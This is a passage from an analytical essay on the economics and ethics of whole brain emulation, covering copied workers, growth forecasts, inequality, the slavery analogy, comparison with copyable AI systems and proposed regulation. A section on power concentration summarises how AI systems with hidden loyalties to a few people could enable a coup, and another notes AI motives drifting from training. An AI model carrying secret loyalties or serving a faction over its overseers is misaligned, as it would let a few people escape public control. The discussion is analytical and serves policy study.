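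A copy of a preserved person might wake up a century after its last memory and learn that the custodian had broken its promise. The copy would then have strong reasons to resent its owner and no reason to be loyal. A reader of Hanson's reply to Shulman doubted that cryonics patients would make good members of a superorganism, because they had put a speculative chance of saving themselves ahead of other people's welfare. That is unfair to many of them, since someone can want to live longer and still care about others. But a person who paid to avoid permanent death seems unlikely to volunteer to be deleted every evening.

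Some patients might be more willing. Anyone who signed up hoping to return as an emulation must already have believed that a copy could be the same person, and might not mind if one copy replaced another. A custodian would need only one suitable person. If 1% of patients would serve willingly, there would be about a 92% chance of finding at least one among Alcor's patients, who number 248 by one count. If only a tenth of the patients had both a well-preserved brain and useful skills, the chance would fall to about 22%. The custodian could not interview people in storage, so it would have to scan them first. At $1 billion per scan, testing the 25 best candidates would cost $25 billion.

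An owner might find it easier to deceive a copy than to find a willing patient. The owner would control everything the copy saw and heard, and could tell the copy that it was in a rehabilitation programme or that its work was paying to revive its husband. A copy doing short, self-contained puzzles might never discover the truth, but one working as an engineer or a lawyer would need accurate information about the modern world and would have many more chances to notice that something was wrong.

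An owner could also use real hostages. If a couple were stored together, the custodian could threaten to destroy one person's brain unless copies of the other cooperated. The threat might make a copy work, but it would be a dangerous way to control someone who had weapons or access to important computers. A custodian that wanted guards or soldiers would do better to copy its own loyal staff, and would probably use unwilling patients only for work it could easily check.

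## Comparison with farming, industry and computers

Hanson doubts that a single project would take over the world, partly because of history. People have switched to much faster economic growth at least twice, first with farming and then with industry. The first group to switch did not displace everyone else in either case. Hanson expects emulation to follow the same pattern, although growth would be far faster.

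### How fast the next era might grow

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) divides human history into three eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate. During about 2 million years of foraging, the population rose from roughly 10,000 to 4 million, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and industrial output now doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry.

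Hanson assumes that the next jump would be of similar size and concludes that the world economy would double every week to a month. However, dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks to three months. Hanson's shorter range is closer to the result in his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output. In the version he prefers, the economy has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years in the industrial era, which it had not yet reached, and would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next era.

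He estimates the date in a similar way. Output doubled about nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and, by 2008, ten times under industry, so another jump might already be overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared, the jump would come around 2075.

Three eras give only two jumps to learn from. Even if the next jump comes from the same distribution as those two, there is only a one-in-three chance that it falls between them, because any of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Another model in the 1998 paper, a sum of four exponential curves, fits the data almost as well as the one Hanson prefers, but its estimates of the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years. When Hanson refitted both models using only data up to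 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold.

The preferred model has also predicted growth poorly since. It put the midpoint of the industrial transition at 2020 and implied that output would by then be doubling every 12 or 13 years. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post on the same historical data, gives a doubling time of more than 20 years for the period after 1995. Its figures for earlier doublings are about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100 and 40. These figures look more like gradual acceleration than a jump between two steady rates, which would leave no typical jump to project forward. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* thinks the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no better than verbal argument.

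History is therefore decent evidence that economic growth can speed up enormously, but very weak evidence for any particular doubling time. The forecast that the economy would double within weeks depends more on how quickly factories could reproduce themselves, which Caplan disputes.

### Who gained from earlier transitions

In his 2008 post *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson argues that the first group to adopt each new mode of growth has gained less than the first group did in the previous transition. The table combines his estimates with figures for manufacturing and his comments on computers.

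| | First humans | Farming | Industry | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover's lead | At most a few thousand people became the ancestors of everyone alive | Incoming farmers supplied 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali | Britain's share of world manufacturing rose twelvefold | A few companies made fortunes, but none took over |
| Speed of spread | Almost no spread to other species | Several thousand years | About a century to Germany and the United States, much longer elsewhere | A few decades |
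| Scarce input and its owners | Land for foraging, with no formal owners | Farmland, owned by landlords and farmers | Factories and machines, owned by investors | Popular standards, controlled by a few companies |
| Those left out | Later migrants from Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones | Many learned to farm, and others lost their land | Manufacturing in China and India collapsed | Most became customers |

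Hanson's farming figures predate most large studies of ancient DNA, so they may be out of date. A bigger problem is that he measures a group's gain by how many people descend from it, and a country can become very rich and powerful without its people having many more descendants. For industry, he notes that Western Europe had about 18% of the world's population in 1500 and that probably no more than half of people today descend from those Western Europeans, which is a gain of less than threefold. He accepts that Western Europe gained more in output.

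Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives each region's percentage of world manufacturing output:

| Year | United Kingdom | France | Germany | United States | China | South Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 19.7 | 8.6 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
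| 1900 | 18.5 | 6.8 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that Britain's share of total world output rose eightfold. Hanson's claim that Britain did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe is true only in the long run. Britain manufactured about half as much as France in 1750 and nearly three times as much by 1880. By 1900 the United States had overtaken Britain, and Germany was catching up.

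Total output was growing, so a country's share could fall even if it produced no less. But manufacturing per person also fell between 1750 and 1900, by more than half in China and about six-sevenths in India, according to Macmillan. Other places fell behind without such a collapse. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. Historians call this split the Great Divergence, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could cause another.

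Hanson finds no sign that any single technology changed the growth of world output between 1950 and 2003, so computers are a guide to how companies compete, not to a new growth era. In the 2008 debate, he argued that who profited from computers depended little on who understood the key ideas early, and more on standards, marketing, regulation and business culture. He expected emulation to cause much greater inequality than computers, but for similar reasons.

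Another of his posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky lists conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to be larger when quality depends on a few design choices or when earlier wins make later ones easier. It tends to be smaller when competitors share standards, buy from each other or can see what the others are doing. A common file format for emulations, for example, would let many companies run the same templates and copy a rival's improvements more easily.

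### Whether knowledge would leak

Hanson thinks the size of past leads depended mainly on whether others could copy the innovation. When early humans developed better brains, chimpanzees could not acquire them, because useful genes rarely cross between species, so the innovation could spread only as humans multiplied. Farmers and manufacturers, however, had neighbours who could learn their methods, which kept their leads much smaller.

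*Outside View of Singularity* suggests two further reasons for the shrinking leads. Groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace one another, and the world has become more interdependent. Each doubling of the economy also takes fewer human generations than it used to, so a group with an advantage has less time to outbreed the others before they catch up.

Emulation would probably reverse the decline in the number of generations per economic doubling. At 25 years per generation, the economy took about 10,000 generations to double among foragers, 36 among farmers and less than one in industrial societies. If copying a mind took up to six hours and the economy doubled every month, each doubling would allow at least 120 rounds of copying. Hanson acknowledges that this part of his argument is sensitive to generation times.

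He also assumes that rivals catch up faster when the economy grows faster. If they instead always stayed one year behind, the leader would be about 5% larger when output doubles every 15 years, twice as large when it doubles every year, and 4,096 times as large when it doubles every month. Rivals would probably have some time to close the gap before growth became that fast. Hanson projects that output would start doubling annually about three years after the first noticeable change.

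Yudkowsky objected to projecting the old pattern at all. Past technical progress came from human engineers whose brains all ran at about the same speed, and he saw no reason for the old trends to continue if much faster minds did the work. He also argued that small differences between minds can have huge effects. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genes, yet chimpanzees take no part in the human exchange of ideas, because explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything it could offer in return would justify.

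But Yudkowsky did not think this applied to ordinary emulations, which he described as "just people in silicon instead of carbon". He thought the danger would come when developers understood the software well enough to upgrade the minds. Humans could not simply install an emulation's upgrades in their own brains, so even a published design might not help them keep up.

Shulman's argument about training one copy and then duplicating it applies to unaltered copies too. Knowledge would spread almost instantly inside the project, but outsiders would learn nothing unless someone leaked the work or stole a template. Shulman thought this would produce cartels with "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

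Hanson replied that he had never denied that projects could keep secrets, and had claimed only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees. This seems right for the first emulations. A competent human engineer could understand and use the design, so the leader would depend on secrecy, and one successful theft could end its advantage. Heavily altered minds might have a more lasting advantage because human rivals might not understand how they worked.

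Forethought also regards the spread of technology as the main obstacle to one country dominating the world economy through AI. In its example, American AI systems direct workers in German factories, so the new machines end up in Germany. Copies of engineers would similarly need other countries' factories and raw materials. Forethought concludes that a country could outgrow all the others only if it had more than half of world output and made a great effort to stop its technology from spreading. Britain's share of manufacturing never reaches a quarter in the table above.

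A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks would become much rarer once no humans knew the important secrets. Emulation would not prevent leaks in this way, because every copied engineer would know the secrets and have human reasons to reveal them.

### When factories can make workers

Emulation would let companies manufacture labour, which no earlier transition did. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson calls human time and attention the one permanent shortage in the economy and notes that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Labour is spread more evenly than most assets because everyone who can work owns their own labour. If companies could manufacture labour, most income would go to the owners of computers, buildings and other capital.

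The decline of farmland is a partial precedent. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that most capital was farmland before the Industrial Revolution, but owning it did not keep landowners in control once the economy changed. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes a 2025 study by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson that attributes much of Britain's growth to the economy becoming less dependent on land.

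Human workers in an emulation economy would be in a similar position to those landowners, but with far fewer assets. A landowner could sell some fields and buy shares in a factory. Most workers have little to sell except their labor, and nobody would pay much for that once copies were cheap.

The workforce could also grow faster than any in history. At the template size estimated earlier, a 1,000-gigabit-per-second link inside a data centre could send one copy in three to six hours. If every copy then helped to load the next ones, the number would double each round and reach a million after twenty rounds, or about two and a half to five days.

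The number of emulated workers can grow suddenly only if the computers to run them already exist, so such growth would favour whoever already owned many computers. A country without enough computers could have excellent templates for these workers and still be unable to use them.

### Plantation slavery

Plantation slavery in the American South is the closest precedent for treating workers as assets that reproduce. A child born to an enslaved mother belonged to her owner, so an owner's workforce could grow without further purchases. The federal census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860, so the number doubled about every 28 years. An owner of emulations could double a workforce in hours because the copies would not need to grow up.

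The analogy works well for political power. The US Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when it allocated seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slave states more influence even though enslaved people could not vote. Slaveholders used this influence to protect their property, and American slavery ended through a civil war. If a country counted copies as residents but let their owners represent them, an owner could gain political representation by buying computers to run more copies.

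It works less well for profit. A buyer who paid $1,200 for a field hand in the 1850s and wanted a 10% annual return had to expect about $120 a year beyond upkeep. Slaves sold for that much because owners could not produce another adult worker quickly. Copying would remove that scarcity and, as Hanson argues, most of the profit from slavery. An enslaved copy would then be worth hardly more than the hardware it ran on, unless its owner had a template that nobody else could match.

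Ownership could also become much more concentrated. The 1860 census counted almost 400,000 slaveholders, who held about ten people on average. Each needed land, overseers and local authorities to return people who escaped. A single company with enough data centres could own more workers than all those slaveholders combined.

### Which comparison supports which forecast

If the design of emulations leaks and other countries can build enough computers, Britain during the Industrial Revolution is probably the best guide to inequality between countries. The leading country would gain a very large share of world output and then lose much of it to imitators, while some poorer countries would fall further behind for generations. Judging by the computer industry, a few company owners would also become extremely rich, but no single company would rule.

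The gap between humans and chimpanzees supports the forecast that one group could dominate everyone else. It could do so only if its rivals were unable to obtain or use its methods for so long that they could no longer catch up. This seems unlikely with the first ordinary emulations, but more plausible if growth became very fast or developers greatly altered the emulated minds.

Slavery is a reason to expect extreme inequality even if knowledge spreads everywhere. Thousands of companies could compete without any of them gaining a lasting lead, and the emulations they own could still have no property and no right to leave. Hanson's pattern of shrinking leads concerns competition between groups that adopt a new technology, so it gives little reason to expect a smaller gap between owners and the workers they own.

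## Comparison with AI systems that can already be copied

Much of the older writing on emulation assumed that scanned brains would be the first software able to do most human work. As of late 2026, AI systems built without scanning anyone's brain are far ahead of emulation. Companies run thousands of copies of these systems on a single research problem, while nobody has yet emulated a mouse's brain.

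### Which came first

Hanson defended the earlier view that emulations would arrive before human-level AI in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He estimated that at past rates of progress ordinary AI would take two to four centuries to reach human ability in a typical subfield, while emulations would arrive within about a century. Recent AI demonstrations did not change his mind, because he remembered earlier ones that had seemed just as impressive. A reader has since commented that the post "has aged badly".

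By autumn 2024, forecasters had largely stopped expecting emulations to come before artificial general intelligence built from scratch. Robin Hanson had bet Matthew Barnett that they would, and Barnett put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. The 71 people who had answered by that autumn gave Hanson a 3% chance.

Hanson's book holds up better than his forecast. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he describes the book as an analysis of what the world would be like if emulations were the first cheap human-level AI. Much of its economic analysis assumes only that owners can copy workers, so it also applies to AI systems. But its chapters on what the copies would want and how they would live depend on the copies being human.

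Copied AI workers already do some of what Shulman imagined for copied engineers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal AI system and includes a version of the proof that a computer can check. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the effort at 10,000 agents over 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year.

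### What each kind of worker costs

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post, estimates that one emulation would need computing power equivalent to 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. A simple model would need fewer, but the post assumes realistic neurons and synapses that can change, because the emulation could not learn without them. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. If the emulation ran at one to five times human speed, each hour of its work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional.

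The gap with AI is much wider. A leading AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours and cost more than $100,000. The post uses a forecast that the world will have about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. These could run about 2,000 emulations, or 2.5 to 5 million instances of a leading AI model at 8 to 16 chips each.

These costs are far above those in most economic writing on emulation. Running one emulation at $40,000 an hour would cost about $350 million a year, 17,500 times the $20,000 a year assumed for a copy in the wage examples. If computing prices halved every two years, closing that gap would take about 28 years. AI running on the same chips would also become cheaper.

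Running an emulation much faster than a human brain is also difficult. The computer has to update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, a step can last only 20 microseconds, and the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At a thousand times human speed, a step would have to last 0.1 microseconds. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so an emulation spread across a data centre could not keep up. Salamon hoped that a four-year lead could provide 4,000 years of thought, but at five times human speed it would provide 20 years.

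Developers might be able to compress an emulation. The post cites a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith that the brain's cognitive work needs about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed biological simulation does. Cutting the computing by that much would lower the cost to $40 an hour, less than many professionals earn. But the usual method would be to train a smaller neural network to imitate the full emulation, and nobody knows whether the result would still think like the same person after months or years. A compressed copy that had come to think very differently from the original would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary AI system.

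### Differences other than cost

| | AI systems | Emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Data from millions of people | One person's brain |
| Cost of a 2,000-word memo | A few cents | More than $100,000 |
| Ownership | Usually the developer | Disputed between custodian, scanning company and copy |
| Legal status | Software | Untested, but probably software at first |
| Motives | Shaped by training, and not always as intended | Those of the original person, if the model is accurate |
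| Ease of testing | Easy to rerun and retrain, only partly understood | Easy to rerun, hard to correct |
| Moral claims | Disputed | Very strong if the emulation is conscious |

An AI developer's legal title to its model is more secure than an owner's title to an emulation. Models and emulations are both built from other people's knowledge, but each writer whose text helped train a language model made a tiny contribution that is hard to trace. An emulation comes from one identifiable person, who may have relatives, an estate and a signed consent form that a court can read, and the emulation itself might also go to court.

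An emulation's motives should be easier to predict than an AI system's, because friends and colleagues may have known the original for decades. This advantage depends on reproducing the biology accurately. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and even a small genetic difference in one enzyme can affect how people think or feel. According to the LessWrong post, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore resemble someone who had taken a drug for years. Larger errors could make it "effectively drunk or insane".

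An owner could put an AI model or an emulation through thousands of staged tests and reset it after each one. If an AI model failed, its developer could train it further. Correcting an emulation would be harder, because removing a single bad trait would require understanding how the brain produces thought, and one attraction of copying a brain is that nobody needs that understanding to do it.

Testing also raises a moral problem. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that acceptable AI development has to avoid both building systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. People disagree about whether today's AI systems can be mistreated, but there would be much less doubt about an accurate emulation. Deceiving and deleting thousands of copies to check their loyalty might be a serious wrong even if it worked.

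### How AI could concentrate power

Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that most useful knowledge used to be in people's heads. No one could hold more than a small part of what a business needed, and the law did not let anyone transfer ownership of what another person knew. Employers therefore had to bargain with many people, which spread both income and influence. Once knowledge is digital, one party can buy it, move it and gather it in one place. Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its output widely, but thinks the recipients would have little power to object if the owners later changed their minds.

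This argument fits emulation even better than it fits AI. A language model learns mainly from what people have recorded, whereas a good template would include skills that the person never wrote down and perhaps could not explain. One important difference is that an emulation's knowledge would still be inside a mind that could refuse to use it. Brynjolfsson's preferred remedy, building machines that help workers do new things instead of replacing them, hardly applies here, because an emulation is designed to replace a person.

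Economists have tried to measure how income would shift. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, defines a "power shift" index as the fraction of all income that goes to AI labour and AI-owned capital. In the simplest version, output is:

Q = A × L^α × M^β × K^γ × N^δ

Here L is human labour, M is AI labour, K is human-owned capital and N is AI-owned capital. The index then works out as:

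S = (β + δ) / (α + β + γ + δ)

The index in this formula depends only on the exponents, so a company could add a billion AI workers without changing it, while human wages, αQ/L, would rise with output. This version describes AI that works alongside people and cannot fully replace them. Hanson's model describes copying better because it adds human and machine workers together. If there are nine machine workers for every human in his model, humans receive a tenth of all wages. Stiefenhofer also gives a more flexible formula, in which AI workers' share grows with their number only when they can replace other inputs fairly easily.

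Even a very high index would not mean that a few people had become powerful, since millions of households might own the machines. Stiefenhofer accepts that wealth would flow to a small elite only if ownership of AI were concentrated, and the same is true of emulations.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is concerned with influence more than income. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can gradually stop serving human interests without anyone planning it. A government that raised most of its revenue from data centres, for example, would have less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. Emulations would weaken citizens' bargaining position in the same way. But copies would remain customers, writers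 and perhaps voters with human tastes, so culture might stay more human than it would under AI, even if people still lost their jobs and political influence.

A group could also take power deliberately. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups identifies three main dangers: leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could get exclusive access to the most capable systems. Any of these would reduce the plotters' need for human helpers. Tomasik writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that computers, unlike human kings, "can reprogram their servants to want to obey", so a digital ruler would have less to fear from rebellion.

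Of the dangers posed by AI systems, personal loyalty carries over most directly to emulations, since a ruler could copy a trusted guard. Secret loyalty might be even harder to find in an emulation than in an AI system. Inspectors can examine the data and instructions used to train a model, but a scanned officer's private allegiance may have left no record outside the brain. Exclusive access to emulations matters less, because they would be slow and expensive, and anyone planning a coup in the next few decades would find AI much easier to obtain. An emulated servant would also be harder to reprogram than software designed to be trained.

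### What emulation might still be for

AI could help make emulation possible. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) mentions simulated people as something AI-assisted cognitive science might produce. The clearest opportunity is in tracing neurons, since correcting tracing errors across a whole human brain by hand would take far too long.

Laboratory work would remain slow, because neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature and a careful team would test its methods on at least one whole mouse brain before destroying a human one. The LessWrong post estimates that emulation would take about six months after the arrival of artificial general intelligence if everything worked the first time, but probably over a year. Without artificial general intelligence, Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, thinks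 the first human model might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, possibly decades later. Either way, emulations would enter an economy that already had cheap AI workers.

Customers would then need a reason to want a human mind in particular. Some might trust an emulated judge or negotiator more than an AI system. According to the post, this demand would probably not be large, because living people with AI tools could do the same jobs with more public acceptance. Families might pay to have a relative back. That demand seems more durable, but they would want only one copy and would be appalled by mass copying.

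### Emulation as a safer route to advanced AI

Some researchers value emulation mainly as an alternative to AI whose goals nobody fully controls. An early version of this argument, in Salamon's talk with Shulman, was that emulations would share human values and that planners could prepare for them because humans are familiar. But Salamon did not expect a world of emulations to last, since emulated researchers could build artificial general intelligence faster than living ones. The hope was that they would build it more carefully.

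Others have proposed going further and making the human-like mind itself superintelligent. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls superhuman minds with a brain-like structure, including emulations, "a solution to AI safety". *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* suggests simulating the growth of a nervous system from the beginning, so that nobody has to be scanned. Its author admits having no expertise and argues only that superintelligence should be safer if it begins with simulated humans.

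*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which responds in part to the 2025 report, accepts that a true emulation would have roughly human values and might make itself intelligent enough to protect humanity from dangerous AI. But it argues that researchers would learn how parts of the brain learn and reason long before they could emulate a whole person, and that AI companies would use those discoveries to build more capable systems. The author thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that most projects would stop in that range.

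Project leaders might try to keep their discoveries secret, but the author doubts that one isolated group could solve such a large problem. They might also use machine learning to fill in whatever they could not measure. The resulting mind could behave like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly drift, because it would not learn as humans do. This seems the most serious difficulty for the safety case, since long-term learning is the hardest part of the brain to measure and would determine what an emulation came to want.

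In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one reader agreed with the post about projects that aim at whole emulations but defended brain mapping. The reader argued that small studies have already measured most of what a map would reveal about the brain's general learning method. A map would add more about human drives such as compassion, which seem to depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. Scientists characterise about ten of these groups a year, so finishing at that rate would take centuries. The post's author was unsure whether mapping alone would help AI companies, but distrusted the general practice of accepting faster AI progress in exchange for safety research.

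Timing may be a bigger obstacle than leaks. The 2026 LessWrong post argues that emulations could help during the development of superintelligence only if governments first agreed to halt AI progress and kept to it while scientists built the emulations. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that politics would allow a halt, for a combined 1%. It also estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before artificial general intelligence arrives would bring emulations forward by 0.3 months, or about nine days.

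Those nine days would matter only if the halt collapsed during them. If it has a constant monthly chance h of collapsing, emulations take T months to build, and extra spending saves d months, the probability of this is approximately:

P = h × d × exp(−hT)

P reaches its maximum of d/(eT) when h = 1/T. If T is 12 months and d is 0.3, the maximum is 0.9%. The inputs are guesses, and a much larger programme might find savings that the author has missed. Still, anyone who wants emulation to replace AI development has to explain how governments would hold back AI that already works while they waited for emulation to work.

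An emulation's human origin also offers only limited protection, because humans have started wars and set up dictatorships, and no human has ever been copied or had their intelligence increased many times over. An emulation might be a safer starting point than an AI system with unknown goals, but the people who chose whom to scan would gain great influence over what came next.

### What title to a preserved brain would be worth

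Cheap AI labour would remove most of the commercial value of a stored mind. In the earlier example, the sole owner of a template could charge $40,000 a year per copy and make $125 billion. If an AI system could do the same work for $5,000, the owner could charge no more than that for a copy that cost $20,000 to run. Even with perfect legal title to the brain, the owner would do better to shut down all the copies. Owning a data centre would be far more profitable, because it could run whichever kind of worker was cheaper.

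Ownership of a preserved body would still have some value where a buyer needed one particular person. A preserved executive might remember trade secrets, and a preserved investor might know the password to a fortune in cryptocurrency. A custodian could sell such information once, and would need only one copy of the mind to get it. Families and admirers might also pay for access to someone they loved or followed. The income could be large for a small organisation, but would not give it much power over an economy.

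A ban on advanced AI that left emulation legal would raise the value of templates much more, because it would remove their cheapest competitor. But the supply of computing power would then limit how many copies anyone could run. The post estimates that the world will have about 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, enough for 5,000 emulations if governments released every chip for that use. A few thousand copies of an outstanding scientist could be very valuable to a state, but they could not replace a workforce or an army. As in the earlier example of a computer shortage, most of the profit would go to whoever owned the hardware.

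Preserved people could still be at risk after copying them is no longer profitable. If AI made old brain tissue cheap to read and computers eventually became cheap enough to run the resulting emulation, someone could copy a person out of curiosity or cruelty.

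## Rules that would change who gains

Most proposed rules for emulation would either restrict who can copy a mind or share out the money that copies earn. Hanson's objection that cheap copies would be easy to hide applies to nearly all of them. He set it out most fully in an argument with the bioethicist James Hughes, who wanted strong regulation.

### The debate between Hanson and Hughes

In the book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes called the future described in Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage in 2006 and replied on a mailing list. The Journal of Evolution and Technology published their emails as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007).

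Hughes feared that mass copying would make inequality much worse and leave voters unable to correct it. He wanted a basic income for everyone and regulation to slow a very fast transition. He also suggested labour laws for copies, including one reserving at least 30% of each copy's computing for its own unpaid interests.

Hanson answered that he had been making a forecast, not a recommendation. He explains in *Disagreement Case Study* that economists usually analyse a lightly regulated case first and then compare it with stricter ones. In his 1994 essay, he had also advised politicians to tax emulations rather than ban them, and to give the money to people who would otherwise lose out.

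Hughes and Hanson disagreed more seriously about who should pay whom. Hughes wanted to redistribute money from the rich to the poor, whether they were humans or copies. Hanson replied that it was unclear who the poor would be. Each copy might earn very little, but a family of a million copies could be rich as a group. Humans would have far higher incomes than copies but would also need much more to live on. A tax on copies to support humans could therefore take money from the poorest workers and give it to people who were better off. Hughes admitted that he did not know whether to treat a family of copies as one rich person or as many poor ones, but he thought he could argue for a roughly equal society without settling this. That is fair as a principle, but a government would need an answer before it could write a tax law. Taxing the profits of template and hardware owners would avoid much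 of the problem.

### The black-market objection

Hanson doubted that regulation could raise copies' pay to more than about ten times its unregulated level. He imagined that a copy costs $1 a year to run, but that the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year. John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year, while running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000, plus the expense of hiding the computers. The copies would be unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, and they would have to do this worldwide, because otherwise businesses could move to "free wage zones".

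Hughes agreed that these rules would require global governance. But he pointed out that people already evade taxes and minimum wage laws, and argued that governments should respond by enforcing the law better. Automatic detection could make enforcement cheaper, as it has for speeding, and voters could decide how much surveillance they would accept.

The strength of Hanson's objection depends on how much hardware a copy needs. At the earlier estimate of 4,500 to 9,000 current chips for a simple model, John Smith's workforce would need 45 to 90 million chips, which nobody could hide. If computing prices halved every two years, then in 24 to 26 years the hardware for a copy would cost as much as one chip does today. Regulators would therefore have an easy job if emulation arrived soon, but hidden copies could be a problem from the beginning if scanning takes several more decades.

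### Safeguards for preserved people

Giulio Prisco, who commented on the debate, hopes cryonics will preserve him until emulation arrives if he dies before then. He warns that someone preserved this way might wake up as a slave in a data-processing farm, along with millions of copies. He wants laws to prevent this and suggests technical locks like those that restrict the copying of films and music, although he expects hackers to get around them.

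A simple first step would be a better consent form, which could ask separately about a scan, a single revival and further copies. A scanning company would have to show regulators the signed answers. This would stop custodians from treating a general gift for research as permission for mass copying. The biggest difficulty is what to do about the roughly 650 people already in storage. Treating their silence as a refusal would protect them from exploitation but might prevent their revival. A reasonable default would be to allow one copy and let it decide whether to make others. The company would need to keep a secure record of every run, because otherwise it could restart the copy repeatedly until the copy agreed.

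A trustee or guardian with the right to sue could enforce these limits after the patient's relatives had died. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse, because someone could imprison or copy one without anyone noticing. A similar agency could protect preserved people before they are scanned. But a private guardian might run out of money during a century of storage, and a public one would answer to a government that might want the emulations for itself.

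Lawmakers could also ban custodians from transferring a body for any purpose the person had not agreed to. They would still have to let a failing custodian transfer its patients to another custodian that accepted the same limits. The limits would have to bind anyone who held the body or any scan of it, even after a takeover of the custodian.

Hanson's objection is weaker here because there are few stored bodies and regulators could count them. Scanning a brain would also probably require a large industrial operation, which regulators could license. After the scan, however, one leaked file could defeat both safeguards.

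### Rights and limits for copies

Bostrom and Shulman think an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. They also propose that two minds with the same functions and experiences should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If so, a faithful copy would have as strong a claim to freedom as the original person. But Bostrom and Shulman do not think consent is enough, because one unusually compliant person could copy themselves into "an enormous exploited underclass". So they would also discourage people from creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created.

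Governments would have to monitor privately owned computers to enforce such rules. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that would search a computer, report whether it had found a crime and discard its memories of the search. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises some of their proposals as too conservative and too focused on human-like minds. The second criticism matters less for emulations, which would be copies of human minds.

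The novelist David Brin, who also commented on the Hanson and Hughes debate, would consider rights for simulated people only after "our myriad cyber slaves" had helped solve humanity's problems. By then, the owners of these simulated people might be rich enough to block any law that freed them.

Another option is to require anyone who makes a copy to provide for it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They expect that governments would either make parents post a bond to cover each child's needs or limit births with permits, and they think similar rules might be acceptable for digital minds. Bonds would protect copies from poverty, but they would also favor large companies, which could afford bonds for a million copies, over free copies who lack the savings to post even one.

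The effect of permits would depend on who received them. In the earlier example of a single profession, a limit of 6.25 million copies would raise the price of a copy's work from $20,000 to $40,000 a year. If the government gave all the permits to one template owner, it would create a monopoly worth $125 billion a year. If it auctioned them annually, the public could collect most of that money.

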